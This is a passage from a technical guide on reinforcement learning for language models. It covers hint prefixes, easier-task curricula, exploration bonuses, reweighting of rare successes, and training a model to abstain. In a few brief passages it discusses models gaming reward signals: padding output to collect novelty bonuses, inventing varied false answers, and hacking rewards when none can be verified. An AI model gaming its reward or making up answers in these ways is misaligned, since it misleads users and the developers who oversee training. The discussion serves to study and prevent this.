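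Low reliance doesn't guarantee a good hint either. One hint that Xia and colleagues present as conceptual puts a diagonal's length "just above 25", when the correct answer is 25. A model could earn reward from that hint without sound reasoning, so developers need to read a sample of the hints.

### PrefixRL: reusing the model's own successes

POPE needs human solutions. PrefixRL, which Setlur and colleagues propose in *Reuse your FLOPs*, instead takes its prefixes from correct rollouts, which a developer may already have from earlier runs. In their main experiments, they sampled the starting model on each problem until it succeeded once, then cut that rollout at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They trained on the 1,000 problems without a prefix and on the 3,000 prefixed versions. As in POPE, they excluded the prefix from the updates.

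The PrefixRL experiments used problems that a Llama-3.1-8B model, first fine-tuned to reason at length, failed in all 512 attempts. The initial search for successes therefore took a lot of computation. Even with that search included, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation of the best alternative, SFT on the same correct rollouts followed by RL. With equal computation, its final accuracy on the unprefixed training problems was 45 points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. PrefixRL raised Llama's accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

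These gains are much larger than POPE's, but the experiments aren't comparable. Setlur and colleagues selected problems that Llama had failed, some of which Qwen may have found easier, while POPE used only problems that Qwen had failed. PrefixRL also used longer prefixes and several per problem.

Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that is best on the combined set of original and prefixed problems is also best on the original problems, provided the prefixes come from correct solutions that some version of the model could produce. Under that condition, training on the altered prompts doesn't teach a fully optimized model to solve the wrong task. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly training reaches such a policy, or how much a model improves on problems without prefixes before then.

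Their evidence for that is experimental. They trained only on prefixed problems and tested with prefixes of every length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at shorter ones, and eventually on unprefixed problems. They call this back-generalization. When all the training prefixes were very long, accuracy on unprefixed problems took up to 800 steps to improve measurably.

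Qu and colleagues' explanation covers part of this, since a model that finishes better from a good intermediate point will benefit whenever it reaches one unaided. Setlur and colleagues argue that training also changes how the model begins, because the same parameters produce the beginning and the end. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the untrained model used that theorem in nearly 90% of its continuations. Training reduced the model's use of the theorem and increased its use of an approach that had appeared in under 2% of those continuations. The same shift appeared in the early part of responses to the bare problem, which training had never touched, so the model was not just copying the prefix. But Setlur and colleagues tracked these strategies by keyword on only two problems.

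A further experiment replaced the prefix with a different problem and its worked solution. The model had to solve a puzzle about scheduling games in a league, with a solved puzzle about friendships in its prompt. Both puzzles involve networks in which every member needs the same number of links. After training, the model solved the league puzzle within four attempts 63% of the time, compared with only 18% after ordinary RL on that puzzle alone. It also solved the friendship puzzle 60% of the time, although it never had to solve that puzzle during training. An unrelated geometry problem in the prompt gave no such benefit. The model had not memorized the friendship solution, since the probability it assigned to that text barely changed.

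Prefixes from another model can work too. Llama improved about as much with prefixes from Qwen as with its own, though training with very long Qwen prefixes carried over poorly to problems without prefixes, even after 800 steps. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's rollouts are less likely to contain the strategic steps that make a prefix useful.

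### Adding easier tasks

If no partial solutions exist, a developer can add easier versions of the task. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on their graph-search task, where every method had failed when the training data contained only graphs with ten branches of ten nodes. They mixed in an equal number of easier graphs and ran ordinary RL.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the hard task? | What it learned |
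|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes | To search branches and backtrack |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No | To try about two branches, then commit to an answer |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No | To look up the answer in the list of connections |
| All three kinds | Yes | To solve every kind of graph in the mixture |

In both failed runs, the training reward leveled off at around 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Each easy task allowed a shortcut that doesn't work on the hard graph. The model doesn't need to search widely when there are only two branches, and it doesn't need to follow a path or turn back when each branch has only two nodes. RL reinforced these shortcuts because they earned reward.

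The graphs with five branches of five nodes require the whole procedure on a smaller scale. A model trained only on these graphs scored about 65% on the hard task, which it had never seen. Training on an equal mixture of these graphs and the hard task raised the score to about 85%. Most of the progress therefore came from transfer, and once the model earned some reward on the hard task, RL could improve its performance there directly.

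Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty level when it isn't clear which will help. This worked in their experiments, but they tested it with only one small model on one synthetic task.

### When easy problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They mixed their 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones that the model initially solved about 30% of the time. The share of hard problems solved rose faster at first, then leveled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Mixing in problems with a starting success rate of about 60% did even more harm.

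Their explanation is ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues identified in *Ray Interference* (2019), before RL was used on language models. It occurs only when improving on one task makes the model worse at another, and the speed of learning on each task depends on how often the model already succeeds at it. Ordinary RL always meets the second condition because its gradient contains the factor p.

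Schaul and colleagues work out the smallest case exactly. Two tasks have two possible answers each, and they share one parameter, which they push in opposite directions. If h is the success rate on the hard task and e the rate on the easy one, then

dh/dt = 2h²(1 − h)² − h(1 − h) × e(1 − e)

The first term is the growth formula for a rare response on its own, and the second is the interference. With h at 0.1% and e at 30%, the second term is about 100 times larger, so the model gets worse at the hard task while it learns the easy one. By the time e reaches 90%, h has fallen to about 0.02%. The interference then fades as the easy task's gradient approaches zero, but h has to grow from a lower starting point, which takes more than four times as long.

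The minus sign comes from the assumption that the tasks conflict. If both tasks push the shared parameter in the same direction, the sign becomes a plus, and h rises to about 0.5% over the same period. Schaul and colleagues measure this by the cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients, which is positive when learning one task helps the other and negative when it hurts. They also show that supervised learning has no such plateaus in this example, even when the tasks conflict, because its speed doesn't depend on current success. A language model has far more parameters, so two unrelated problems need not conflict this strongly.

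Qu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by training on just two problems at a time, one hard and one easy. They compared two easy problems with similar starting success rates, one very similar to the hard problem and one very different, judged by numerical representations of the problems' texts. With the different one added, the model learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

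The result for the similar problem is less clear. According to the paper's text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than with the hard problem alone. Either way, it did much less harm than the unrelated problem. Only a guided version of the hard problem clearly sped up learning.

### Relatedness and the size of the step

Easy tasks may help when they are related to the hard task and hurt when they are not, which would explain much of the conflict between the two studies. The useful graphs were small copies of the hard one, while a set of competition problems covers many topics and methods. Setlur and colleagues' experiment with the league puzzle also supports this explanation.

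But similarity of subject can't fully explain the results, because the graphs with two branches were the same kind of puzzle as the hard ones, with nearly the same prompt, and training on them still failed. Success seems to depend on whether the strategy that earns reward on the easy task also works, at least occasionally, on the hard one.

The size of the step between tasks matters too. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a small transformer that must apply a list of operations in the right order and earns reward only for the correct final result. It can already perform each operation, so it only has to learn which one comes next. RL can learn short lists directly, but for long ones the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with length.

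They then mix lists of different lengths, each longer than the last by a fixed ratio. With a moderate ratio, the model begins to improve on the next length while the previous one still supplies a useful gradient. With a large ratio, the model masters one length, then makes almost no visible progress on the next for a long time before suddenly improving. During this plateau, training on the shorter lists still sharpens the relevant mechanism, but slowly, because those lists are nearly solved. Multiplication experiments showed a similar pattern: models progressed steadily to longer numbers when trained on a smooth range of digit counts, while large gaps led to long delays or plateaus that never ended.

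The other results fit this reasonably well. Going from five branches of five nodes to ten branches of ten doubles both dimensions, whereas each of the failed graphs required a fivefold jump in one. Qu and colleagues mixed problems the model never solved with problems it solved 30% or 60% of the time, with nothing in between. The easier set, which left the larger gap, did more harm. The easy problems were probably too far from the hard ones in both difficulty and method, and the experiments can't separate the two causes. Adding related problems of intermediate difficulty to the same mixture would be a more direct test.

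This also explains why guided prompts work so well. A hard problem with part of its solution included is an easier task that is as closely related to the original as possible, and the length of the prefix controls how much easier it is. When partial solutions are available, they are therefore a safer choice than a collection of easy problems.

To test whether an easy task helps with a hard one, the developer can train briefly on the easy task alone and then measure the behavior rate on the hard task. If the rate goes up, the easy task is worth including. If the model masters the easy task but the rate on the hard task doesn't change, adding more tasks like it is unlikely to help.

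### A curriculum for disagreement

Developers can rank graph problems by size and mathematics problems by success rate, but it is less obvious what an easier version of disagreeing with a user would be. They can still order prompts by how often the model already shows the behavior. The following example is untested.

Training might begin with obvious factual errors that the user mentions in passing, such as placing the Nile in South America. Later prompts could contain a subtle error in a long argument from a confident user who claims expertise. Changing one thing at a time would keep the steps small. For example, the developer could first make the user more confident while keeping the error obvious, then make the error harder to find.

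Both failures in the graph experiment probably have counterparts here. A model that always objects earns full reward unless each level also includes true claims, some of them stated confidently. And if the model can recognize every early error from memory, it may never learn to check an argument, so some early prompts should contain a short calculation or inference with an obvious mistake. The worked case on abstention describes a two-stage training scheme for admitting ignorance.

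Partial solutions need more care when the rare behavior is a decision, such as objecting to a user's wrong figure, than they do in mathematics. If the prefix is "That isn't right", it already contains the decision, and the updates train only the explanation that follows. It is better to end the prefix just before the decision, for example after the reasoning that works out the correct figure but before comparing it with the user's. The choice of whether to object is then part of the model's own output, so the reward trains it directly.

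## Paying for variety: exploration bonuses and extra weight on rare successes

Hints and easier tasks change the prompts a model trains on. A developer can also leave the prompts alone and change the reward each rollout gets. An exploration bonus adds reward for responses that are new or unusual for the model, whether they are right or wrong. Reweighting gives extra credit only to rare successes. The difference matters most when every rollout on a prompt fails, because a bonus can still change what the model tries, while reweighting has no successes to reward.

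### Counting answers

Ordinary RL can reduce variety even on questions that the model hasn't solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared RL runs with drawing the same number of samples from the model before RL. RL solved training questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer than sampling did. It also produced fewer different answers to the questions it had yet to solve. Those questions had given no reward gradient, so the narrowing probably carried over from questions the model had solved.

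Their remedy is to count final answers. This is feasible in mathematics because the untrained model gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many samples. Each rollout earns

bonus = min(1, √(1/N))

where N is the number of times training has sampled that answer to that question. A new answer earns 1, an answer seen four times earns 0.5, and one seen 100 times earns 0.1. The trainer scales the bonus and adds it to the advantage. A group of eight wrong answers then has a gradient after all, which pushes hardest toward the reasoning behind the least familiar answers.

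The easiest way to get this bonus would be to reason as before and then write an arbitrary number. Song and colleagues therefore mask the final answer, leaving its tokens out of the update. The gradient changes only the reasoning, so the model can't increase its bonus just by learning to state unusual answers after the same reasoning.

With this bonus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B solved more training questions, but test results improved clearly in only one setting. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus rewards too many repeat visits to wrong answers. A mathematics checker makes no random errors, so one visit is enough to rule an answer out, yet the bonus is still 0.5 on the fourth visit. Subtracting a constant such as 0.5 turns the bonus into a penalty once an answer has come up more than four times. They also drop the bonus when every rollout in the group is correct, since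 it would otherwise penalize the model for repeating a correct answer. This version beat GRPO on test questions at nearly every number of attempts.

If the bonus depends on counts over all of training, the model could earn it by filling a batch with eight copies of whichever answer is currently rarest. An alternative method penalizes repeats within the batch. On unsolved questions, it produced 5.4 different answers per eight rollouts, compared with 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for the counting method. It solved fewer training questions than the counting method but kept more variety at the end of training.

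### Novelty in hidden states

Many responses have no short final answer to count. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty from the model's internal activations instead. They average the last layer's activations over a response and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The bonus is

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over the comparison responses

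where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose every vector has length 1. If n earlier responses point in exactly the same direction as the new one, the bonus is 1/(λ + n). If the new response is at right angles to all of them, the bonus is 1/λ. The formula therefore acts like a count that also covers responses which are similar without being identical.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the method without any training. The model sampled a large pool of responses, and the algorithm repeatedly picked the most novel one for checking. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made finding a correct answer over 50% more efficient, measured by responses checked, on four mathematics and coding tasks. The method reduces checking but not computation, because the model still has to generate the pool. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing or got worse, perhaps because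 its activations represent its responses poorly. The method also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The researchers suspect that incoherent responses look novel but are no more likely to be correct.

During training, the reward included the bonus, which measured novelty only within each group of rollouts. Plain GRPO improved Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's results when it had few attempts at each problem but worsened them when it had many. With the bonus, the trained model matched or beat the original model with many attempts too. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems with 80 attempts at each as the plain GRPO model did with 256.

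### Curiosity, and how to cap it

A cheaper measure of novelty is how surprising the model finds its own response. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, turned to this after trying to count responses by sorting their vectors into cells. Most responses landed in the same cell or neighboring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished them. Their curiosity bonus uses B, the average of −log p over the response's tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. The total reward is

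r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

where r is the task reward, α scales the surprise, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1, κ is 4 and ω is 1. The bonus can then raise its reward to −0.75 at most, so no amount of surprise makes a wrong answer's reward positive. If wrong answers scored 0, the cap would also be 0, and only correct answers could earn a bonus.

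Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.6% on four mathematics benchmarks with the bonus and 48.2% with plain GRPO. This improvement depended on reducing ω during training, since a constant ω gave no average gain. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on how much several reward predictors disagreed. With 4 or 16 predictors, this bonus gained about two points over ordinary PPO.

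*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates counts for text that almost never repeats exactly. Each time a stretch of text occurs, the method trains a second network to predict 20 fresh coin flips, coded as +1 or −1. The flips are random, so the best prediction for text that has occurred n times is the average of its n sets of flips. The mean square of that average is about 1/n, so its inverse estimates the count. The network makes similar predictions for similar texts, so the estimate also includes near repeats.

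The method filters the bonus heavily. It ignores isolated spikes and excludes meaningless repetition, needless code and rare characters, which a model might write only to collect the bonus. Adding the method to *DAPO* raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.2% to 44.9%.

The exploration bonus recovered little of the variety that RL had removed on Spider, a database-query test. Before RL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 94.6% of the tasks within 16 attempts. It solved 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% after GRPO with the bonus. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.7% with GRPO and 78.0% with the bonus, so the trade was still worthwhile for someone who samples once.

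These safeguards can remove the bonus where it is most needed. Zhang and colleagues let the bonus change each advantage by at most a fixed share of its size. When every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero, so the bonus must be zero too. Their method can therefore change what the model learns only on prompts it sometimes solves.

Dai and colleagues' cap is looser because it applies to the reward before GRPO computes advantages. When every answer in a group is wrong, the more surprising ones can still score above the mean, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation can turn slight differences in bonus into advantages of normal size. This lets the model explore before it has any successes, but it is then learning only from how surprising its answers are.

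### Extra weight for unlikely successes

With reweighting, the grader still determines what counts as good. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studies reweighting on proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. GRPO improved a theorem-proving model's results with up to 16 attempts, but the trained model did worse than the original with hundreds of attempts.

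To find out why, He et al. sorted the correct proofs in each group by their initial probability and checked which had become more likely by the end of training. GRPO often raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely. The researchers call this rank bias and attribute it to the optimizer, since the objective doesn't favor likely proofs. The rich-get-richer effect described in the first section would produce the same pattern.

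Their unlikeliness reward is

reward = R × (1 − β × (G − rank)/G)

where R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, G is the group size, β is 0.25, and rank counts up from 0 for the likeliest rollout in the group. Suppose seven of eight proofs are valid and the invalid one is the least likely. Under plain GRPO, each valid proof has an advantage of 0.38. With the unlikeliness reward, the likeliest valid proof drops to 0.04 and the rarest rises to 0.70. An invalid proof earns 0 however unusual it is, and the trainer still skips groups whose proofs are all valid or all invalid.

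The method improved results when the model had many attempts but slightly worsened them when it had only one or two. With this method, the model also proved more of the 9,600 training theorems, trying each one 32 times.

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

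Making two updates on each batch gave nearly the same gain without changing the reward. He and colleagues explain that the first update raises the probability of likely proofs to the clipping limit, so the second mainly raises the probability of rare ones. All the modified runs also used a stronger KL penalty, but a control run with only that change barely improved on the untrained model. The gains are useful, but earlier work had already proved these theorems, and the model could prove most of them before training.

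### Dividing by the success rate

The unlikeliness reward shifts credit between successes on the same prompt. The maximum-likelihood objective shifts it between prompts. Ordinary RL maximizes the average success rate p, and Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximizing the average of log p instead. Its gradient on each prompt is

gradient of log p = (1/p) × gradient of p

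so the objective divides the ordinary gradient by the success rate.

In the two-response model from the first section, ordinary RL raises the successful response's logit at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate. The logit rises at 0.0099 on a prompt with 1% success and at 0.25, about 25 times as fast, on a prompt with 50% success. Dividing by p changes these rates to 0.99 and 0.5, so the logit now rises about twice as fast on the harder prompt. If p were known exactly, the behavior would go from 0.1% to 50% in about 4 units of time, as it does with demonstrations, instead of 506.

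A trainer has to estimate p from the rollouts, so in practice each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by that mean. A single success in 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 15, compared with 3.9 in GRPO. With eight successes in 16, both methods give +1 to each success and −1 to each failure. If no rollout succeeds, the update is zero.

This limits what the method can do for very rare behavior. The table shows how much each objective multiplies the gradient of the success rate on average when the reward is either 0 or 1.

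| Objective | Success rate 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Maximum likelihood, groups of 16 | 15 | 14 | 2 |
| Maximum likelihood, exact | 10,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Pass@8, exact | 8 | 7.5 | 0.06 |

With groups of 16, the multiplier never exceeds 15, because most groups contain no success. Larger groups help because they contain more successes and bring the objective closer to the exact one.

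Tajwar and colleagues first tested this on image classification, where they could compute the exact objective. Ordinary RL made almost no progress from a low starting success rate, even with 1,024 samples per image, while their method closely matched training on the exact objective when it had enough samples. For the maze tests, they first trained the model briefly with supervision so that it would sometimes succeed from the start. Their method then did better with 4 rollouts per maze than ordinary RL with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO with 128.

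They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, their method matched or beat GRPO with one attempt per problem. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same success rate. The method currently requires rewards of 0 or 1, so a developer who grades answers on a scale would have to choose a threshold.

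### When the model never succeeds

Several methods of encouraging variety have failed on problems that the model could not solve. Qu and colleagues tried three of these on the problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts.

The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more next tokens. Unlike the curiosity bonus, it doesn't depend on which token the model samples. Entropy rose sharply early in training and never came back down, so token choice became close to random. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary RL.

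Qu and colleagues then raised the upper clipping limit so that the probability of rare successes could grow faster. This also raised entropy without solving more problems. They explain that a single large step toward a rare success makes the model less confident in its usual tokens without teaching it to reproduce the new solution. The model then samples more erratically, and the effect builds on itself. Results were very sensitive to the limit, so a moderate increase may still be harmless, as it was in *DAPO*.

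The third attempt was to optimize pass@k directly. The larger k was, the fewer problems the model solved and the lower its average reward. If no rollout ever succeeds, pass@k is zero for every k, so the new objective gives no more guidance than the old one. When a success does occur, the method shares some of its credit with the failed rollouts in order to encourage variety. This narrows the gap between success and failure, which slows learning when successes are scarce. (Related max@k objectives, which reward the best of several attempts, appear in the worked case on new ideas.)

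This seems to conflict with the maximum-likelihood results, because the gradient of log p is itself a weighted sum of pass@k gradients for every k:

gradient of log p = gradient of pass@1 + ½ × gradient of pass@2 + ⅓ × gradient of pass@3 + …

But the mixture keeps the ordinary pass@1 term, so it still trains on a problem after the success rate reaches 50%, when pass@8 nearly stops. Its estimator also gives failed rollouts no credit. Tajwar and colleagues used a different set of problems, a broad one that included many the model could sometimes solve. Their method would still have given no reward gradient on a group with no successes.

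Prakash and Buvanesh examined why three other methods stayed at a zero success rate on the graph with ten branches of ten nodes. One of them, VinePPO, is a credit assignment method, meaning that it works out which steps deserve the reward. It scores each reasoning step by how much the step raises the success rate of fresh continuations. A step's score is zero if all the continuations fail both before and after it. VinePPO therefore had no reward to assign on this graph, even though its rewards look dense because every step gets a score.

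Progress Rewards gets its continuations from a second model, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried it with models that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. Between 50% and 60% of steps now had nonzero scores, but the success rate stayed at zero, and the trained model often filled its responses with repeated characters or words. They suspect that the second model was too different from the one being trained, so steps that helped the second model did not help the trained one.

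Best-of-N training rewards the model when at least one of N attempts succeeds. When nearly every attempt fails, its formula puts very large negative weights on the failures, and lowering the probability of so many responses at once made the model degenerate into repetition. A stronger KL penalty prevented this but didn't produce a success. The method failed even on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which ordinary RL learned. None of these three methods directly rewards novelty, so the graph experiment doesn't test the count-based or representation-based bonuses.

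### How far a bonus can search

An exploration bonus can lead a model to its first success if there are few alternatives to try. With 50 possible answers, a model that avoids repeating wrong ones soon finds the right one. But in the previous section's toy problem, where random guessing takes about a million rollouts, even a perfect bonus that prevented every repeat would only reduce that to about half a million, because it wouldn't indicate which of the untried series of choices were more promising.

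Song and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified problem with many lines of reasoning and few final answers. With counting answers, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of answers, but only if learning about one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer. Without that assumption, the problem can be as hard as trying every line of reasoning separately.

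A developer who sees occasional successes should start by giving them extra weight, because this strengthens behavior the grader has already approved. If there are no successes, an exploration bonus is worth trying when there are few distinct outcomes and they are easy to check. Otherwise, partial solutions or easier related tasks are better because they provide information about the right direction.

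### Honesty and disagreement

A novelty bonus can work against honesty. Suppose training uses the count-based bonus, and the model faces a question it can't answer. Each new false guess earns a bonus of 1. The first "I don't know" also earns 1, but the hundredth earns only 0.1. Unless the task reward outweighs this difference, training will encourage the model to make up more varied answers.

The curiosity bonus similarly favors an objection when the user is right, because agreeing is the usual response and an objection is novel. It can also reward odd wording that leaves the substance unchanged. A developer who can describe the desired behavior in an instruction already knows what to look for, so using that instruction to generate samples is a more direct way to make the behavior common.

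The curiosity bonus preserved a link between the model's token probabilities and correctness, which may matter for honesty. Dai and colleagues found that early in ordinary GRPO training, the model gave higher token probabilities to correct responses than to wrong ones, but this difference later vanished. It persisted with the bonus, because the wrong answers with the highest token probabilities earned the smallest bonus and so lost the most probability. That could make the probabilities more useful for detecting errors, but they did not measure whether the model became more likely to say that it was unsure.

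Reweighting suits these behaviors better, as long as the reward separates the behavior from its common substitutes. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to any response that doesn't endorse it. If 60% of rollouts hedge and 1% correct the user plainly, the success rate is 61%, and the maximum-likelihood objective gives the plain correction no more weight than the hedge. The unlikeliness reward might favor the correction, but it ranks responses by the probability of their exact text, so a long hedge could rank as rarer than a short correction. A developer could instead have a classifier label each response as a hedge or a correction and give extra weight to the rarer label, though this is untested.

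Extra weight also magnifies the grader's mistakes. When a behavior is rare, even a small error rate can make most apparent successes false, and each false success that is alone in its group of 16 gets an advantage of 15. The proof checker in He and colleagues' experiments makes almost no errors, but a learned judge of honesty or tact will make some, and training would then reinforce whatever caused them. Tuyls and colleagues list exploration without verifiable rewards as an open problem because the model may discover new ways to hack the reward.

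## Worked case: teaching a model to say it does not know

A model that answers every question will make up some of its answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors, called hallucinations, to both main stages of training. Pretraining causes them even if the training text contains no mistakes, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely for the model to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

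Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions. But most graders give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so RL makes the model admit ignorance less often. Self-distillation from full solutions can also make it express doubt less often. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

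Accuracy, the main score usually reported, hides the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, yet it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

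### Penalizing wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main tests score answers, because a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the rule: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. Let λ be the size of the penalty and q the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns on average

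q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice only when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 puts this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. On the SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks first under any penalty above about 0.04.

Some experiments instead fix the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and vary the reward for abstaining, a. The threshold is then (1 + a)/2, so an abstention reward of 0 again gives 50% and a reward of −0.5 gives 25%.

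In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues add that a test should state its penalty for errors. The test can then measure whether a model abstains more when the penalty is higher.

The threshold describes the best policy for a given penalty, but training may not produce that policy. Some models trained with such rewards never abstain, while others abstain on nearly everything.

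### When the model never abstains

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model, on mathematics problems with open answers. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and prompted the model to write "I don't know" unless it was certain. The figures below are percentages of test problems.

| Training | Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
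|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.03 |
| RL only | −0.25 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT with random "I don't know" labels, then RL | −0.5 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" on problems the model had failed, then RL | −0.5 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 |

At an abstention rate of 0.03%, only about one group in 420 contains an abstention, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues attribute the problem to insufficient exploration, and their results on medical multiple-choice questions support this. Those questions listed "I don't know" as an option, and the same model chose it 6.6% of the time before training. With RL alone, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.3 then increased the abstention rate from 0% to 100%.

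SFT overcame the rarity of "I don't know" answers on the mathematics problems. Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know", and after RL the model abstained on 39% of problems. It gave about half as many wrong answers as the untrained model, but its accuracy was 11 points lower.

The model with SFT was right on 57% of the problems it attempted, while the model trained with RL alone attempted every problem and was right on 66%. With an abstention reward of −0.5, the first model's average reward is −0.1 and the second's is 0.32. The SFT stage made abstention common enough to train, but it produced a worse model even by its own reward. This isn't very surprising, because a model trained on random labels learns to abstain but not when to.

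Labels based on the model's actual errors worked worse than random labels, though they should have worked better. About 60% of the examples with error-based labels had "I don't know" as the answer, and Jha and colleagues think that RL could not repair the damage. They suggest keeping the share of abstentions at 20–30% for error-based labels and perhaps 10–20% for random ones.

The test set had only about 100 problems, so the true rate behind the 39% could be anywhere from about 30% to 49%, and a model that never abstained in the test could still have a true abstention rate of up to 3%. The difference between 0% and 39% is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

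### When the model abstains on everything

Suppose a group of eight contains seven wrong answers and one abstention. The mean reward is −7λ/8, so the abstention is 7λ/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is √7 × λ/8. GRPO divides one by the other:

advantage of the abstention = (7λ/8) / (√7 × λ/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The size of the penalty cancels out, so a penalty of 0.1 pushes the model toward abstention as hard as a penalty of 10. GRPO would push the model equally hard toward a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones.

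*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the groups that affect how often a model learns to abstain. Early in training, most of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, which led to what the paper calls an abstention trap. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a batch size of 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention. Every group then had zero reward variance, so further training could not move the model away from always abstaining.

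The cancellation probably also explains an abrupt jump in abstention in another experiment. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different abstention rewards, keeping the reward for a wrong answer at −1. With an abstention reward of −1, the model answered nearly every question. With −0.9, it answered far fewer, although under the threshold formula it should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Raising the reward further made little difference.

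They used groups of five. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a group contains four answers and one abstention. With an abstention reward of −1, the abstention's advantage averages −0.36 over the possible outcomes. With a reward of −0.9, it averages +0.51, because all four answers are wrong 41% of the time and the abstention then gets an advantage of 2, however slightly its reward exceeds theirs. Raising the reward by 0.1 therefore makes training encourage abstention instead of discouraging it, on a question that the model should still answer.

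Larger changes in the reward had little effect. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, but the model answered 52%, 51% and 47% of the questions in one dataset. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, this share varied by less than five points across the three rewards. Jha and colleagues found that Granite responded more gradually after SFT on its own errors. Its abstention rate rose from 5% to 81% as the reward rose from −0.95 to −0.25. So the jump doesn't always occur, but a developer can't assume that a chosen penalty will produce the intended threshold.

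### Why the KL penalty does not prevent collapse

A KL penalty should stop a model from drifting far from its starting point. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that it can fail to do this for abstention. In their model, the policy first chooses whether to answer. Let A be its probability of answering, v the logit behind that choice and v₀ the starting logit. The gradient for v on one question is

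A(1 − A) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first two terms in the bracket come from the reward, and the last comes from the KL penalty, which has weight β. The factor A(1 − A) multiplies all three terms, so as the model stops answering, the penalty's pull back toward the starting model weakens along with the reward gradient. For a model that started out answering 88% of questions, this pull is about 56 times weaker at an answer rate of 0.1% than at 50%.

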